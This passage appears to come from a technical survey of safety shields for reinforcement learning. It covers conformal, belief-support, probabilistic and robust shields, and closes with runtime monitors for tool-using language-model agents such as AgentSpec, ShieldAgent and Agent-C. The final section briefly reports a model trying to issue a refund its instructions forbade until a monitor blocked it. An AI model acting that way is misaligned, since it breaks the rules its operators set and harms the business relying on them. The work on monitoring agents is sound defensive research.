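Scarbro and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated wheeled robot instead of the aircraft. The model had 15 states, which combined five distances from the centre line with three headings. They measured how often the network produced each prediction set in each state, and used these frequencies to calculate what would happen over runs of up to 30 steps. The baseline was a shield that used only the network's top prediction.

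Conformal prediction generally lowered the probability of failure, and raising the coverage from 95% to 99% and 99.5% lowered it further. But higher coverage meant larger prediction sets, so the robot got stuck more often. The conformal shield completed more runs than the baseline at 95% coverage and fewer at the higher settings. Some of the safety gain comes from stopping, because a stuck robot cannot leave the taxiway. An aircraft on the ground can stop and call for help, but one in the air needs another fallback.

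### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The 95% is an average over images. If one state accounts for 2% of the calibration images, the prediction sets could miss it every time and still contain the true state for 98% of images. The figure also applies to one image at a time. If errors were independent, the chance that 30 sets in a row all contained the true state would be 0.95³⁰, about 21%.

Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove that an allowed action is safe with probability at least 1 − α if perception is perfect afterwards. They could not, because their calibration images came from a robot placed at random, while a shielded robot visits the positions its policy and shield lead it to. They did prove a bound for whole runs, but it applies only to perfect perception. If the robot never gets stuck, its probability of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps,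 this allows a failure probability of up to 96%.

Changing the policy can reduce coverage even if the camera and the network stay the same. Suppose the prediction set contains the true state for 99% of images near the centre line and 70% of those near the edge. If a tenth of the calibration images come from near the edge, overall coverage is about 96%. If a new policy spends half its time near the edge, coverage falls to about 85%.

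Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call this control-based shift. They distinguish it from deployment shift, in which the same state produces different readings than before, as it might in fog. Collecting new calibration images with the shielded robot would help with control-based shift, but the new images would change the shield and therefore the positions the robot visits. Scarbro and Mangal suggest repeating the process but leave open whether this would yield the guarantee they want.

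### Using the history to narrow down the state

The conformal shield uses only the current image, although earlier observations can rule out some of the states in its set. For example, with the tank gauge, whose error is up to one litre, a reading of 93 alone leaves 92, 93 and 94 as possible levels, so the shield must keep the valve closed. But if earlier readings had narrowed the level to 92 or 93 and the valve has stayed closed since, the level cannot be 94, so the shield can safely let the policy open the valve.

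The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the controller receives observations that may not identify the state. A belief state is the probability distribution over the possible states, given all actions and observations so far. The belief support is the set of states with probability above zero, which was {92, 93} in the tank example. The shield updates the support after each action and observation by collecting every state the action could lead to from the current support, then removing those that could not have produced the observation.

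A designer can then solve the game with belief supports as positions instead of states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined shields of this type with deep reinforcement learning. Their shields kept agents away from bad states and from dead ends where they could no longer reach their goal. If the agent must avoid the bad states and reach the goal with probability 1, only the support matters, so the designer needs to know which transitions and observations are possible but not how likely they are. The model may include extra transitions when the task is only to avoid bad states, but its transitions must match the real ones exactly when the agent must reach a goal, for much the same reason as in the earlier locked-door example.

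Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six small simulated worlds. An unshielded learner violated the specification in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes per world, and the shielded learner never did. Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input did not make it safe. In one maze, an agent that could have been in either of two columns moved south because this earned a high reward in one of them, and it hit an obstacle in the other.

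They also switched the shield off during training. Doing so all at once led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, while phasing it out led to 27 and 5. Phasing it out let the learner experience the penalties for unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of those actions.

### The cost of tracking every possibility

A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports. Finding a winning policy is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the model. Many supports never occur in practice, and Carr and colleagues used a logic solver instead of listing them all. They computed a shield in 2 seconds for a maze with 37 states and about 137 billion possible supports. Their largest model, with 5,976 states, took 167 seconds. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits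 the growth by using smaller sub-shields, each with an upper bound on the size of its belief supports.

Belief supports can also make a shield too cautious, because a state with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as the most likely one. If a neural network can mistake any state for any other, even occasionally, its observations never rule out a state. The support then grows until no action is safe in all its states. Scarbro and Mangal found that the shield of Carr and colleagues can be too conservative to be usable.

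Their own shield reintroduces the probabilities. They assume that the designer knows how the system moves and has labelled images for each state. From these images they estimate how often the network gives each output in each state, with a confidence interval for each estimate. For example, if the network gives a particular wrong output for 4 of 200 images of a state, a 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Because the rates are estimated separately for each state, they do not change when a new policy visits the states in different proportions.

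Any rates within the intervals could be the true ones, so each history leads to a set of possible beliefs instead of a single one. The shield allows action a only if every belief b in this set satisfies

Σ b(s) ≥ β, summed over the states s where the ordinary shield allows a.

With β = 0.95, for instance, every possible belief must give a probability of at least 95% to the states where the action is allowed. The intervals contain all the true rates with high probability, and if they do, every allowed action meets a stated lower bound on safety over a finite number of steps. If fog moves the rates outside the intervals, the guarantee no longer holds. Computing a safe outer limit for the set of beliefs was too slow for Scarbro and Mangal's largest models. A version that samples beliefs can handle larger models, but they give no such guarantee for it.

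### Continuous values on a finite grid

The models so far have had finitely many states, but water levels, positions and speeds are continuous. The usual solution is to divide the range of values into cells and treat each cell as one state. To keep the guarantee, the model must allow a move from cell C to cell C′ whenever at least one point in C can lead to a point in C′.

This over-approximation makes the shield more cautious. If at most 1.5 litres could flow into the tank each second, three seconds would add at most 4.5 litres, and opening the valve would be safe at any level below 95.5. With one-litre cells, however, a level of 93.9 can rise to 95.4 in one second, so the model must allow a jump of two cells every second, although the real level cannot rise by two cells three seconds in a row. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 94 litres or above. With half-litre cells, 1.5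 litres is exactly three cells, and the limit rises to 95.5.

Smaller cells take more computation, because halving their width doubles their number once for each continuous variable. With two variables, such as position and speed, there are four times as many cells, and with six there are 64 times as many.

A grid can also miss what happens between two observations. Suppose a drone flies at 12 metres per second towards a pole that stands between 5.4 and 5.7 metres from its starting point. The shield receives the drone's position every 0.1 seconds, and the grid cells are one metre wide. At one observation the drone has flown 4.9 metres, and at the next it would have flown 6.1. Both positions are in cells without an obstacle, but the drone would hit the pole between them.

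To prevent this, the model must include every cell that the drone crosses during the step. A drone that starts between 4 and 5 metres crosses the cell from 5 to 6, so the shield forbids the move. Sarwar and colleagues also calculate the motion between observations. Their cruise controller acted once a second, and the enforcer inserted a slow-down command between two of those steps.

### Shields for hybrid systems

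Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. The main example in Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, is a ball that falls under gravity and reverses direction when it hits the ground, losing a random part of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds, a player chooses whether to hit the ball, and the shield must ensure that the ball never stops bouncing.

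Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the grid is also a shield for the real system if the grid includes every possible transition. But for many systems with nonlinear motion, no algorithm can decide exactly which transitions are possible. A designer can instead over-approximate them with a tool that calculates bounds on the motion. This took 41 hours for the ball with 3.6 million cells. A run with coarser time steps took more than 24 hours and classified even the starting state as unsafe.

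Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate the motion from evenly spaced points in each cell and record where it leads. With 16 points per cell, this took 19 minutes. But the simulations may miss transitions, so the theorem no longer applies. On a grid with 900,000 cells, a shield based on four points per cell let the ball stop during testing. With 16 points, they found no violations in a million episodes.

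The test policy chose its actions at random because a trained one might rarely have challenged the shield. But a million random episodes are limited evidence about a policy trained for reward, since training can lead it repeatedly to a flaw that random actions almost never reach.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the method. The tool checks safety only in the states where the controller acts, so it would miss a brief collision between two decisions. The designer can prevent this by having the model enter an error location on collision and stay there, as the ball model does when the ball stops. The tool also samples random effects from their distribution instead of testing the worst case, so it can miss rare events unless the designer increases the number of simulations.

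Leaving a variable out of the grid is also risky, because the tool starts every simulation with that variable at its value in the initial state. If the designer of the tank's shield left out the time since the valve last changed, and the valve was free to move in the initial state, every simulation would start with a valve that could change at once. The resulting shield would let the level rise too far before closing the valve.

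### Numbers in the specification

A grid is not the only way to handle infinitely many values. Rodríguez and colleagues synthesize shields from LTL modulo theories, which replaces simple labels with statements about numbers or other data. In their example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the system answers with an integer y:

G ((x < 10 → X (y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)).

If x was 5 at the previous step and is 10 now, y must be greater than 9 and at most 10. If the policy outputs 11, it violates the specification, and the shield replaces the 11 with 10.

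Although x has infinitely many possible values, only three cases matter: below 9, exactly 9, and 10 or more. Every x within a case gives the system the same possible combinations of truth values for "y > 9" and "y ≤ x". For example, if x is below 9, the system can make both comparisons false by choosing y = 9, but if x is 9, no choice of y makes both false. The method replaces the comparisons with true-or-false variables and adds a formula that records which combinations are possible. An ordinary synthesis tool then solves the resulting finite game. While the system runs, a solver finds a value of y that produces the chosen combination, and it can pick the value closest to the policy's proposal.

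The method requires an algorithm that can decide statements of the form "there are values of some variables such that, for all values of the others, …". Such an algorithm exists for linear arithmetic but not for integer arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, because no algorithm can decide even whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution.

Each comparison can also use values from only one step. The designer cannot write "the next level is at most 2 litres above the current one", so the specification cannot contain the tank's flows directly. If comparisons could use values from different steps, a specification could simulate a two-counter machine, and realizability would be undecidable.

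Even where the method works, designers often don't compute the least restrictive shield because it takes too long. A version that is faster to compute treats every x below 10 as if it were 9, the hardest case. If x is 0 and the policy proposes 2, this shield may replace it with −1, although 2 would have been harmless.

### Acting on old observations

Data takes time to collect, process and transmit, so even an accurate observation describes a past state. The shield must therefore choose an action that is safe in every state the system could have reached since.

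A one-second delay makes some tanks impossible to protect. Without the delay, the 8-litre tank has a shield only because the controller can wait for a reading of 1 before it opens the valve. With the delay, if the valve is closed and the latest reading is 2, the level may now be 1 or 2. Keeping the valve closed could empty the tank if the level is 1, and opening it could add 6 litres and fill the tank if the level is 2. Neither action is safe, and the environment can always bring about this situation. A 9-litre tank still has a shield, because opening the valve is safe at both levels.

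With a delay, the shield must store the actions it has taken since the last available observation, because that observation alone is not enough to choose the next action. If the observation is one second old, the current level depends on whether the valve was open during that second. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the resulting game as equivalent to an ordinary game with exponentially many states.

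Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid building this whole game at once. If the system loses from a state with a short delay, it also loses from that state with a longer one. Their algorithm therefore solves the game for a delay of one step, removes the losing states, and continues with a delay of two steps. The worst case is still exponential in the delay.

The shields were tested in a driving simulator, with half-second steps, and in a grid world where a robot collected treasure while avoiding a child. The table gives the time to compute a shield that protects pedestrians from a car, and the robot's results over 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs.

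| Delay in steps | Seconds to compute the pedestrian shield | Treasures collected by the robot | Interventions by the robot's shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 34 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 119 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected over a third less treasure because its shield had to keep it further from the child's last known position. In the driving simulator, the model allowed a pedestrian to move one metre per step, so after three steps the pedestrian could be three metres from the observed position. The shield therefore made the car brake earlier. A shield protects only against delays up to the number of steps assumed during synthesis, so it can fail if an overloaded network delays data for longer.

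Rounding continuous positions and speeds to a grid also caused errors that occasionally left the pedestrian shield in states with no allowed action. The car never violated the safety specification in these tests, but in those states the shield no longer guaranteed compliance.

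## Shields with probabilities and learned models

The pedestrian shield could keep its car at a safe distance because its model limited pedestrians to one metre per step. Designers cannot always find such a limit for other road users. If the model lets an oncoming car swerve across the centre line at any moment, a car on a narrow road may have no safe action for a worst-case shield to allow. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with sensors and actuators. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, but if they can fail at every step, hardly any useful behaviour is safe. Designers can instead give each event a probability and limit the risk rather than rule it out.

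### The usual probabilistic shield

Over an endless run, an event with a small fixed probability at each step eventually happens with probability 1. Designers therefore usually limit the risk over a finite horizon of h steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. The usual probabilistic shield, like the taxiing aircraft's shield in the previous section, allows an action if the system can still keep the risk within the horizon at or below a threshold ε after taking it.

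Let xₖ(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from state s within k steps. It is 1 if s is already unsafe, and x₀(s) is 0 for every other state. The remaining values follow one step at a time:

xₖ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The risk of an action a is the same sum for that action alone, with k = h. The shield allows a if this risk is at most ε. The computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

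Suppose wind gives a drone next to a building a 5% chance of hitting it on any move, and the drone otherwise reaches open air, where it is safe. One cell further out, the best move has a 5% chance of ending next to the building and otherwise also reaches open air. The lowest collision risk next to the building is 0.05, whether over one step or two. One cell further out, it is 0 within one step and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 within two. With h = 2 and ε = 0.01, the shield allows the best move from the outer cell but no move from the inner one. When no move is allowed, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* falls back to the actions with the lowest risk, so even a single action can exceed the threshold.

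An earlier version, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a threshold δ. The safest action therefore always passes, even if every available action is dangerous.

### A limit on each step does not limit the total

Koenighofer and colleagues use a thought experiment to show what the usual shield fails to guarantee. At each of four steps, an agent chooses between a safe action A and a risky action B, and the specification limits the probability of failure over the four steps to 0.1. A policy meets the specification if it takes B at most once. This holds if, for example, B fails with probability 0.1 each time.

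| Rule for the shield | Most that a policy can do | Highest total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow B if choosing A from then on keeps the remaining risk within 0.1 | Take B four times | 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34 |
| Allow B only if the policy has not taken it before | Take B once | 0.1 |
| Never allow B | Take A four times | 0 |

The usual shield follows the rule in the top row. At every step it calculates that using B once and then A would meet the limit, so it allows B, without counting the risk from earlier steps.

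Koenighofer and colleagues nevertheless prefer this rule. A shield that counts past risks may block an action because of a danger the agent has already survived, and such shields tend to be restrictive and hard to compute. Never allowing B works here, but in other models the same caution would block every action even though safe policies exist.

If the specification limits the share of flights that fail, the shield has to take past risk into account, even though past risks no longer matter for a drone in mid-flight. For example, an operator who sends out 1,000 drones and accepts 100 crashes would lose about 344 under the usual shield, which ignores past risk.

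A shield can also allow too much risk if its horizon is too short. In one experiment in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chose between two roads and had to stay on its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe, while the other gave more reward but carried a risk of slipping at each step. The threshold was 5%. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent learned to take the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe. But longer horizons can greatly reduce reward. In another task, where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

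### No shield can allow every safe policy

For worst-case safety, one shield is both correct and least restrictive. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that such a shield does not always exist for probabilistic safety. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state model in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

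In their example, with the numbers adapted to drones, a depot sends each drone north or south with equal probability. Each district has a shortcut with a 20% chance of a crash and a detour with none, and the limit on crash risk is 0.1 per flight. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one district has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it is safe. A policy that takes the shortcut in both has a risk of 0.2, so it is unsafe. When a drone flies north and its policy proposes the shortcut, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the policy would have done in the south, which cannot be observed on this flight.

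The designer therefore has to build an assumption about the other branch into the shield. Assuming the safest behaviour there makes the shield allow both shortcuts, which together exceed the limit. Assuming the most dangerous behaviour makes it block both. Heck and colleagues describe shields between these extremes, which they call saturated, that are safe but could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. One saturated shield allows the shortcut only in the north and another allows it only in the south, so the designer has to choose between them.

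Heck and colleagues build safe shields from logs of the choices an agent proposed. They add one logged choice at a time and keep it only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The same method works while the agent is running if the shield changes only between episodes. If the shield could approve new choices during an episode, it would approve the northern shortcut on a first flight to the north and the southern one on a first flight to the south. Each approval would be safe by itself, but the policy's total risk on that first flight would be 0.2.

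They tested their shields on small simulated tasks with agents including one trained only for reward. Each cell below gives that agent's probability of failure, followed by the percentage of its choices that the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | No shield | Worst-case shield | Shield that compares each action with the safest one | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (85%) |
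| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |

The shield that compared actions one step at a time often made no difference, as in both rows, and on other tasks was often as strict as the worst-case shield. The shield built from logs could allow more than the worst-case shield because it used almost the entire risk limit. In most tasks it needed about 40,000 construction steps to approach its final permissiveness, because it learned about each history separately.

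### A budget for the remaining risk

Another way out is to have the policy reveal its plans. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number y to the shield's memory, which limits the probability of a violation from now on. It starts at the limit p in the specification. When the policy chooses an action a, it also assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state s′, and the shield accepts the choice only if

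Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ≤ y, and v(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

Here β(s′) is the lowest achievable risk from s′, or a slightly higher number if the exact value is too slow to compute. If s′ is unsafe, β(s′) is 1. After the transition, the new y is the budget of the state the system reached.

The first condition means the budget cannot rise on average. Every run that ends in an unsafe state ends with a budget of 1, so the probability of such a run is at most the initial budget, p.

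In the thought experiment, the budget starts at 0.1. Taking B leads to failure with probability 0.1, so the condition is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.1. This forces v = 0, so only A is allowed after one use of B. If B failed with probability 0.05 instead, a first use would leave a budget of 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053, enough for one more, and the total risk of two uses would be 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The remaining budget is slightly more than 0.05 because the drone survived the first use, so the budget does include some credit for averted risks.

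The budget also resolves the problem at the depot. Before the drone leaves, the policy must divide its budget between north and south. To take the northern shortcut it needs 0.2 in the north, which leaves nothing for the south because the average may not exceed 0.1. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers only shields that receive just the history and the current choice. Here the policy also commits in advance to a budget for branches that may never occur. This makes learning harder, because the policy has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act.

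### Sets of probabilities and an adversary

All these shields depend on the transition probabilities P, which designers rarely know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget to robust MDPs, in which each state and action has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. An imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the set at every step and may use the entire history to do so. The shield accepts the policy's choice only if the budget condition holds for the worst distribution in the set. If the policy chooses its action at random, the average over its actions has to meet the condition.

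The worst-case shields of earlier sections are the extreme case in which each set contains every distribution over the possible next states and the limit p is 0. The adversary can then steer the system to any of those states, as the environment can in a safety game.

The soundness theorem guarantees that any policy that obeys the shield always has an allowed choice and violates the safety specification with probability at most p, whatever the adversary does. The theorem requires a finite set of safety-relevant states and an initial value of β that is at most p. It also requires β to be consistent, meaning that in every state some action keeps the worst-case average of β over the next states at or below its value in the current state.

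The optimality theorem says that the best policy behind the shield earns nearly as much as the best safe policy. If rewards lie between −Z and Z and the discount factor is γ, the loss is at most

2Zε/(1 − γ), where ε = e/(e + p − β₀).

In this formula, e is the largest error in β, and β₀ is the value of β in the initial state. With Z = 1, γ = 0.99, e = 0.001 and 0.05 of slack between β₀ and p, the loss is at most about 3.9 out of a highest possible return of 100. If β is exact, the loss is zero.

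This theorem has two more conditions: β₀ must be strictly below p, and the sequence of states that the shield tracks must determine the full sequence of real states. Without the second condition, the best safe policy might take a risk in one real state and avoid it in another that the shield cannot distinguish from the first, so the shield could not verify that the average risk is low enough. The second condition always holds if the shield receives the full state. It fails in one of the paper's tests, where the shield does not track a data buffer that empties at random. The policy in that test is still safe, but the theorem does not bound how much reward it loses.

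### From samples to intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain the sets of probabilities by sampling. For every state and action, they count how often each next state follows and turn each count into a Clopper–Pearson interval. If an outcome occurred k times in N trials, the upper end of the interval is the probability at which k or fewer occurrences would have a chance of τ/2. The lower end is the probability at which k or more would have that chance. The interval excludes the true probability at most a fraction τ of the time.

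Suppose a drone tried an action 1,000 times and crashed 40 times. With τ = 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.029 to 0.054. But all the shield's intervals must be correct at once. If the model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and the designer wants 95% confidence in the whole model, τ has to be 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which widens the interval to about 0.02 to 0.07.

The shield plans for the upper end of the estimated crash risk, here 0.07 per use. If the limit for the whole flight is 0.1, the shield allows the action only once, because two uses could carry a total risk of more than 0.13. If the true risk is 0.04, two uses would stay within the limit, with a total risk of about 0.078. With 10,000 trials and 400 crashes, the upper end falls just below 0.05, and the shield allows two uses.

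A shield that treated the observed frequency as exact would be less cautious. If the true risk is 0.04, a sample of 100 trials contains two or fewer crashes about 23% of the time. An estimate of 0.02 from two crashes would let the policy take the action five times, with an estimated 0.096 probability of at least one crash, when the true probability is 0.18.

### Transitions that never appeared

If none of 1,000 trials ended in a crash, the interval with τ = 0.05 runs from 0 to 0.0037. More trials lower the upper end but never bring it to 0, so no amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible. Unless something else rules the transition out, the adversary may send the system from any state into a crash with probability 0.0037 at every step. Over 100 steps, the worst-case crash probability is then 31% whatever the policy does, so no shield could meet a limit of 0.1.

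One remedy is to give the shield the set of possible transitions and learn only their probabilities. Another is to assume that every transition that exists has probability at least p_min. If the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states then add up to more than 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for an unobserved next state. For example, if all N trials led to the same next state, the lower end of its interval is (τ/2)^(1/N). With τ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.05, 72 trials are enough to exclude every other next state. With p_min = 0.001, it takes 3,688.

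Data cannot confirm p_min, just as it cannot confirm that a transition is impossible. If a propeller breaks once in 100,000 moves and the designer assumes a minimum of 0.001, the shield will exclude a transition that exists after enough trials. Both remedies therefore rely on the usual kind of environment model, a list of which states can follow which, and take only the probabilities from data.

### What the experiments show

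Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two variants each of three simulated environments: a media-streaming buffer, a grid world with bombs, and a version of Pac-Man. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, and set the confidence in each learned model to 0.95. They compared their shields with one that used the exact probabilities and one that treated the observed frequencies as exact.

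The shields that used observed frequencies often missed the required safety probability with small or moderate samples, although their policies often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever they existed, but with few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit, as in the Pac-Man variant where the agent's moves could slip. With more samples, the robust shields became less strict, and their rewards approached those of the shield with exact probabilities.

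The safety measurements are coarse. Each evaluation counted violations in 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. One bomb-world variant required 99% safety, but a policy that is only 95% safe would complete 15 episodes without a violation 46% of the time. For that requirement, the theorem is much stronger evidence than the test. The rewards may understate what the method can do, because the implementation raised the budget of every next state by the same amount instead of learning how to divide it.

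The samples also came from a simulator. The bomb world has 225 positions and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples for each pair of position and action requires 22.5 million trials, including moves onto bombs. Nobody could collect such data with a real drone, because estimating the probability of a crash this way involves crashing the drone.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a fixed set of records from a policy already in use. They assume that the designer knows which transitions exist, and compute the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but gives a margin of ±√(ln(2/τ)/(2N)) around the estimate. For 40 crashes in 1,000 trials and τ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043, so the upper bound is 0.083 instead of 0.054. In most of their tests, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved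 both average and worst-case performance, especially when data was scarce. But to keep the computation manageable, the shield ignores the risk already taken in a run. With high confidence, each allowed action leaves a sufficiently safe way to continue, but the total risk of a run can still exceed the threshold, as in the thought experiment.

### Learning the model while the shield is running

If no simulator or old data exists, the system has to learn the probabilities as it acts. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* (August 2026) starts with only the list of possible transitions. Every 1,000 episodes, it re-estimates the probabilities from all the data the learning agent has gathered while exploring, then computes a new shield.

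If an action's risk is estimated at between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic shield allows it. A robust shield can end up blocking a safe action permanently, because the agent never takes the action and so never collects the data that might show it to be safe. The method therefore lets the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions. When the random choices had to respect the shield, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

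The effect on safety varied. Near the gravity well, an unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% of a shield that had the exact probabilities from the start. In a task where an aircraft had to keep away from another, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The agent had found a mediocre route early and collected most of its data there. The intervals narrowed along that route but stayed wide elsewhere, so the robust shield rated the route as safer than better alternatives and kept the agent on it.

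These results come with no guarantee about the total risk. The shield ignores past risk, a fallback rule chooses the action when none meets the threshold, and the random exploration bypasses the shield. The default interval estimate also has no finite-sample guarantee. A variant with Hoeffding intervals has one, but it needs more data, and in some cases it never became precise enough to be useful.

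### When the probabilities change after sampling

A confidence of 0.95 means that if many teams each collected their own data and built their own model, at least 95% of the models would contain the true probabilities. With a limit of 0.1 per flight, a drone's chance of crashing on a flight, calculated before the data are collected, is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. But all drones that use the same model share its errors, so if that model does not contain the true probabilities, the limit can fail for the entire fleet at once.

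The 0.95 also does not cover changes after sampling ends. Suppose engineers measure the risky action in summer, with 400 crashes in 10,000 trials, and the shield allows two uses per flight. In winter the true risk rises to 0.08, and two uses have a total risk of 0.15. More summer data would not have helped, because it only narrows the interval around the summer value.

Updating the model can be slow to correct this. If the system adds 1,000 winter trials with 80 crashes to the summer data, the combined estimate is 0.044, and the interval still ends far below the winter rate of 0.08. If it discards the summer data, the upper end for the winter trials alone is about 0.12, so the shield forbids the action entirely, although one use would be within the limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* assumes that the environment does not change, so it does not address this problem.

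Robust shields tolerate changes that stay inside their intervals, because the adversary may pick new probabilities at every step. A designer who expects harder winters can therefore raise the upper end of the interval to 0.08 by hand. The soundness theorem still applies, since it doesn't depend on where the intervals come from. But the guarantee then depends on the designer's assumption that the winter probability is at most 0.08, which the summer samples cannot support.

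The policy can also cause the change. Suppose engineers record how often other drivers brake when a robot car pulls out, while it still seldom does so. A policy that gets more reward by pulling out will do it more often, and drivers who have learned to expect this may brake less or leave no gap. An MDP requires the outcome probabilities to depend only on the current state and action, but they then also depend on what drivers have learned from the car's past behavior. The more the policy exploits the sampled probabilities, the less accurate they become.

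## Shields for language-model agents that use tools

The policies discussed so far choose from short lists of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. In a language-model agent, a large language model reads a task and writes its actions as text. It calls tools that query a database, send an email or run code, reads the results and then calls more tools. The correctness theorem for safety shields holds for every policy, including such an agent, but its premises are harder to meet when actions are commands and messages.

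Suppose a company has the rule "no customer record leaves the company". A simple safety automaton for this rule has two working states, Clean and Exposed. It starts in Clean and moves to Exposed when the agent reads a customer record. In Exposed, any message to an outside address leads to Error. This automaton closely resembles Schneider's automaton that forbids sending messages after reading a file. It is stricter than the rule because, after the agent reads a record, it also forbids outside messages that contain no customer data, such as a lunch order to a caterer.

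An automaton for the exact rule needs only one working state, and it moves from that state to Error when an action has the label "sends a customer record outside". The hard part is deciding which actions get that label.

### From text to labels

An agent can write infinitely many different messages, but the shield needs only finitely many labels for them, as it does for the tank's continuous water level. For rules about individual customers or trips, the shield must also track which customer or trip each call concerns. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from company manuals, such as one that requires an agent to check a route's distance before booking travel. The shield tracks this rule separately for each pair of cities, so checking Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. A solver checks conditions on the details of a call, such as the requirement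 that business class be booked only for an urgent reason.

The text of an action often does not determine its label, which is a harder problem. The command "python report.py" is the same whether the script draws a chart or uploads the customer database. Turing's result on halting implies that no program can determine, for every script, whether it will ever send anything. An email to the sales team's internal address stays inside the company unless the mailing list includes an outside contractor. In Exposed, an email that was harmless can lead to Error once a contractor joins the list.

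One approach is to search the text for warning signs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as "before a transfer, if the recipient is not family, ask the user". The conditions are ordinary program functions. One checks whether the code an agent is about to run contacts a website that is not on an approved list. The check doesn't use a language model unless the chosen response is to have the agent reconsider.

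In a test with 750 risky instructions, the agent tried to run code for 422, and handwritten rules flagged 333 of these programs. People then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run as harmless. Of the 89 programs the rules missed, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the dangerous code. Without those categories, the handwritten rules flagged 91%. Rules written by a language model flagged 87%, partly because some recognized only the sensitive files named in the examples. For a simulated household robot, handwritten rules stopped every hazardous task, and completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

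Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, rely more on language models. GPT-4o extracts temporal-logic rules from policy documents, and while the agent runs, language models and other tools decide which basic statements in those rules are true. A program then formally checks each rule. A violated rule does not necessarily block the action, because the rules have learned weights and the system compares how well acting and not acting fit the weighted rules. Chen and colleagues chose this comparison to reduce false alarms from badly extracted rules, but because of it, the formal check does not guarantee compliance.

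ShieldAgent correctly judged 90.4% and 91.7% of recorded web-agent runs under two kinds of attack. GuardAgent, an earlier guard based on a language model, correctly judged 81.4% and 84.8%. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged about 5% of safe runs. When it supervised a live agent on the software platform GitLab, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%.

A shield can avoid some of this guesswork by looking up facts that the text leaves out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that can query the databases behind the tools. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to an account other than the one that had paid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C it refused, because the system looked up the original payment method and found that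 the call broke the rule. A shield for customer records could similarly look up who is on a mailing list before an email goes out.

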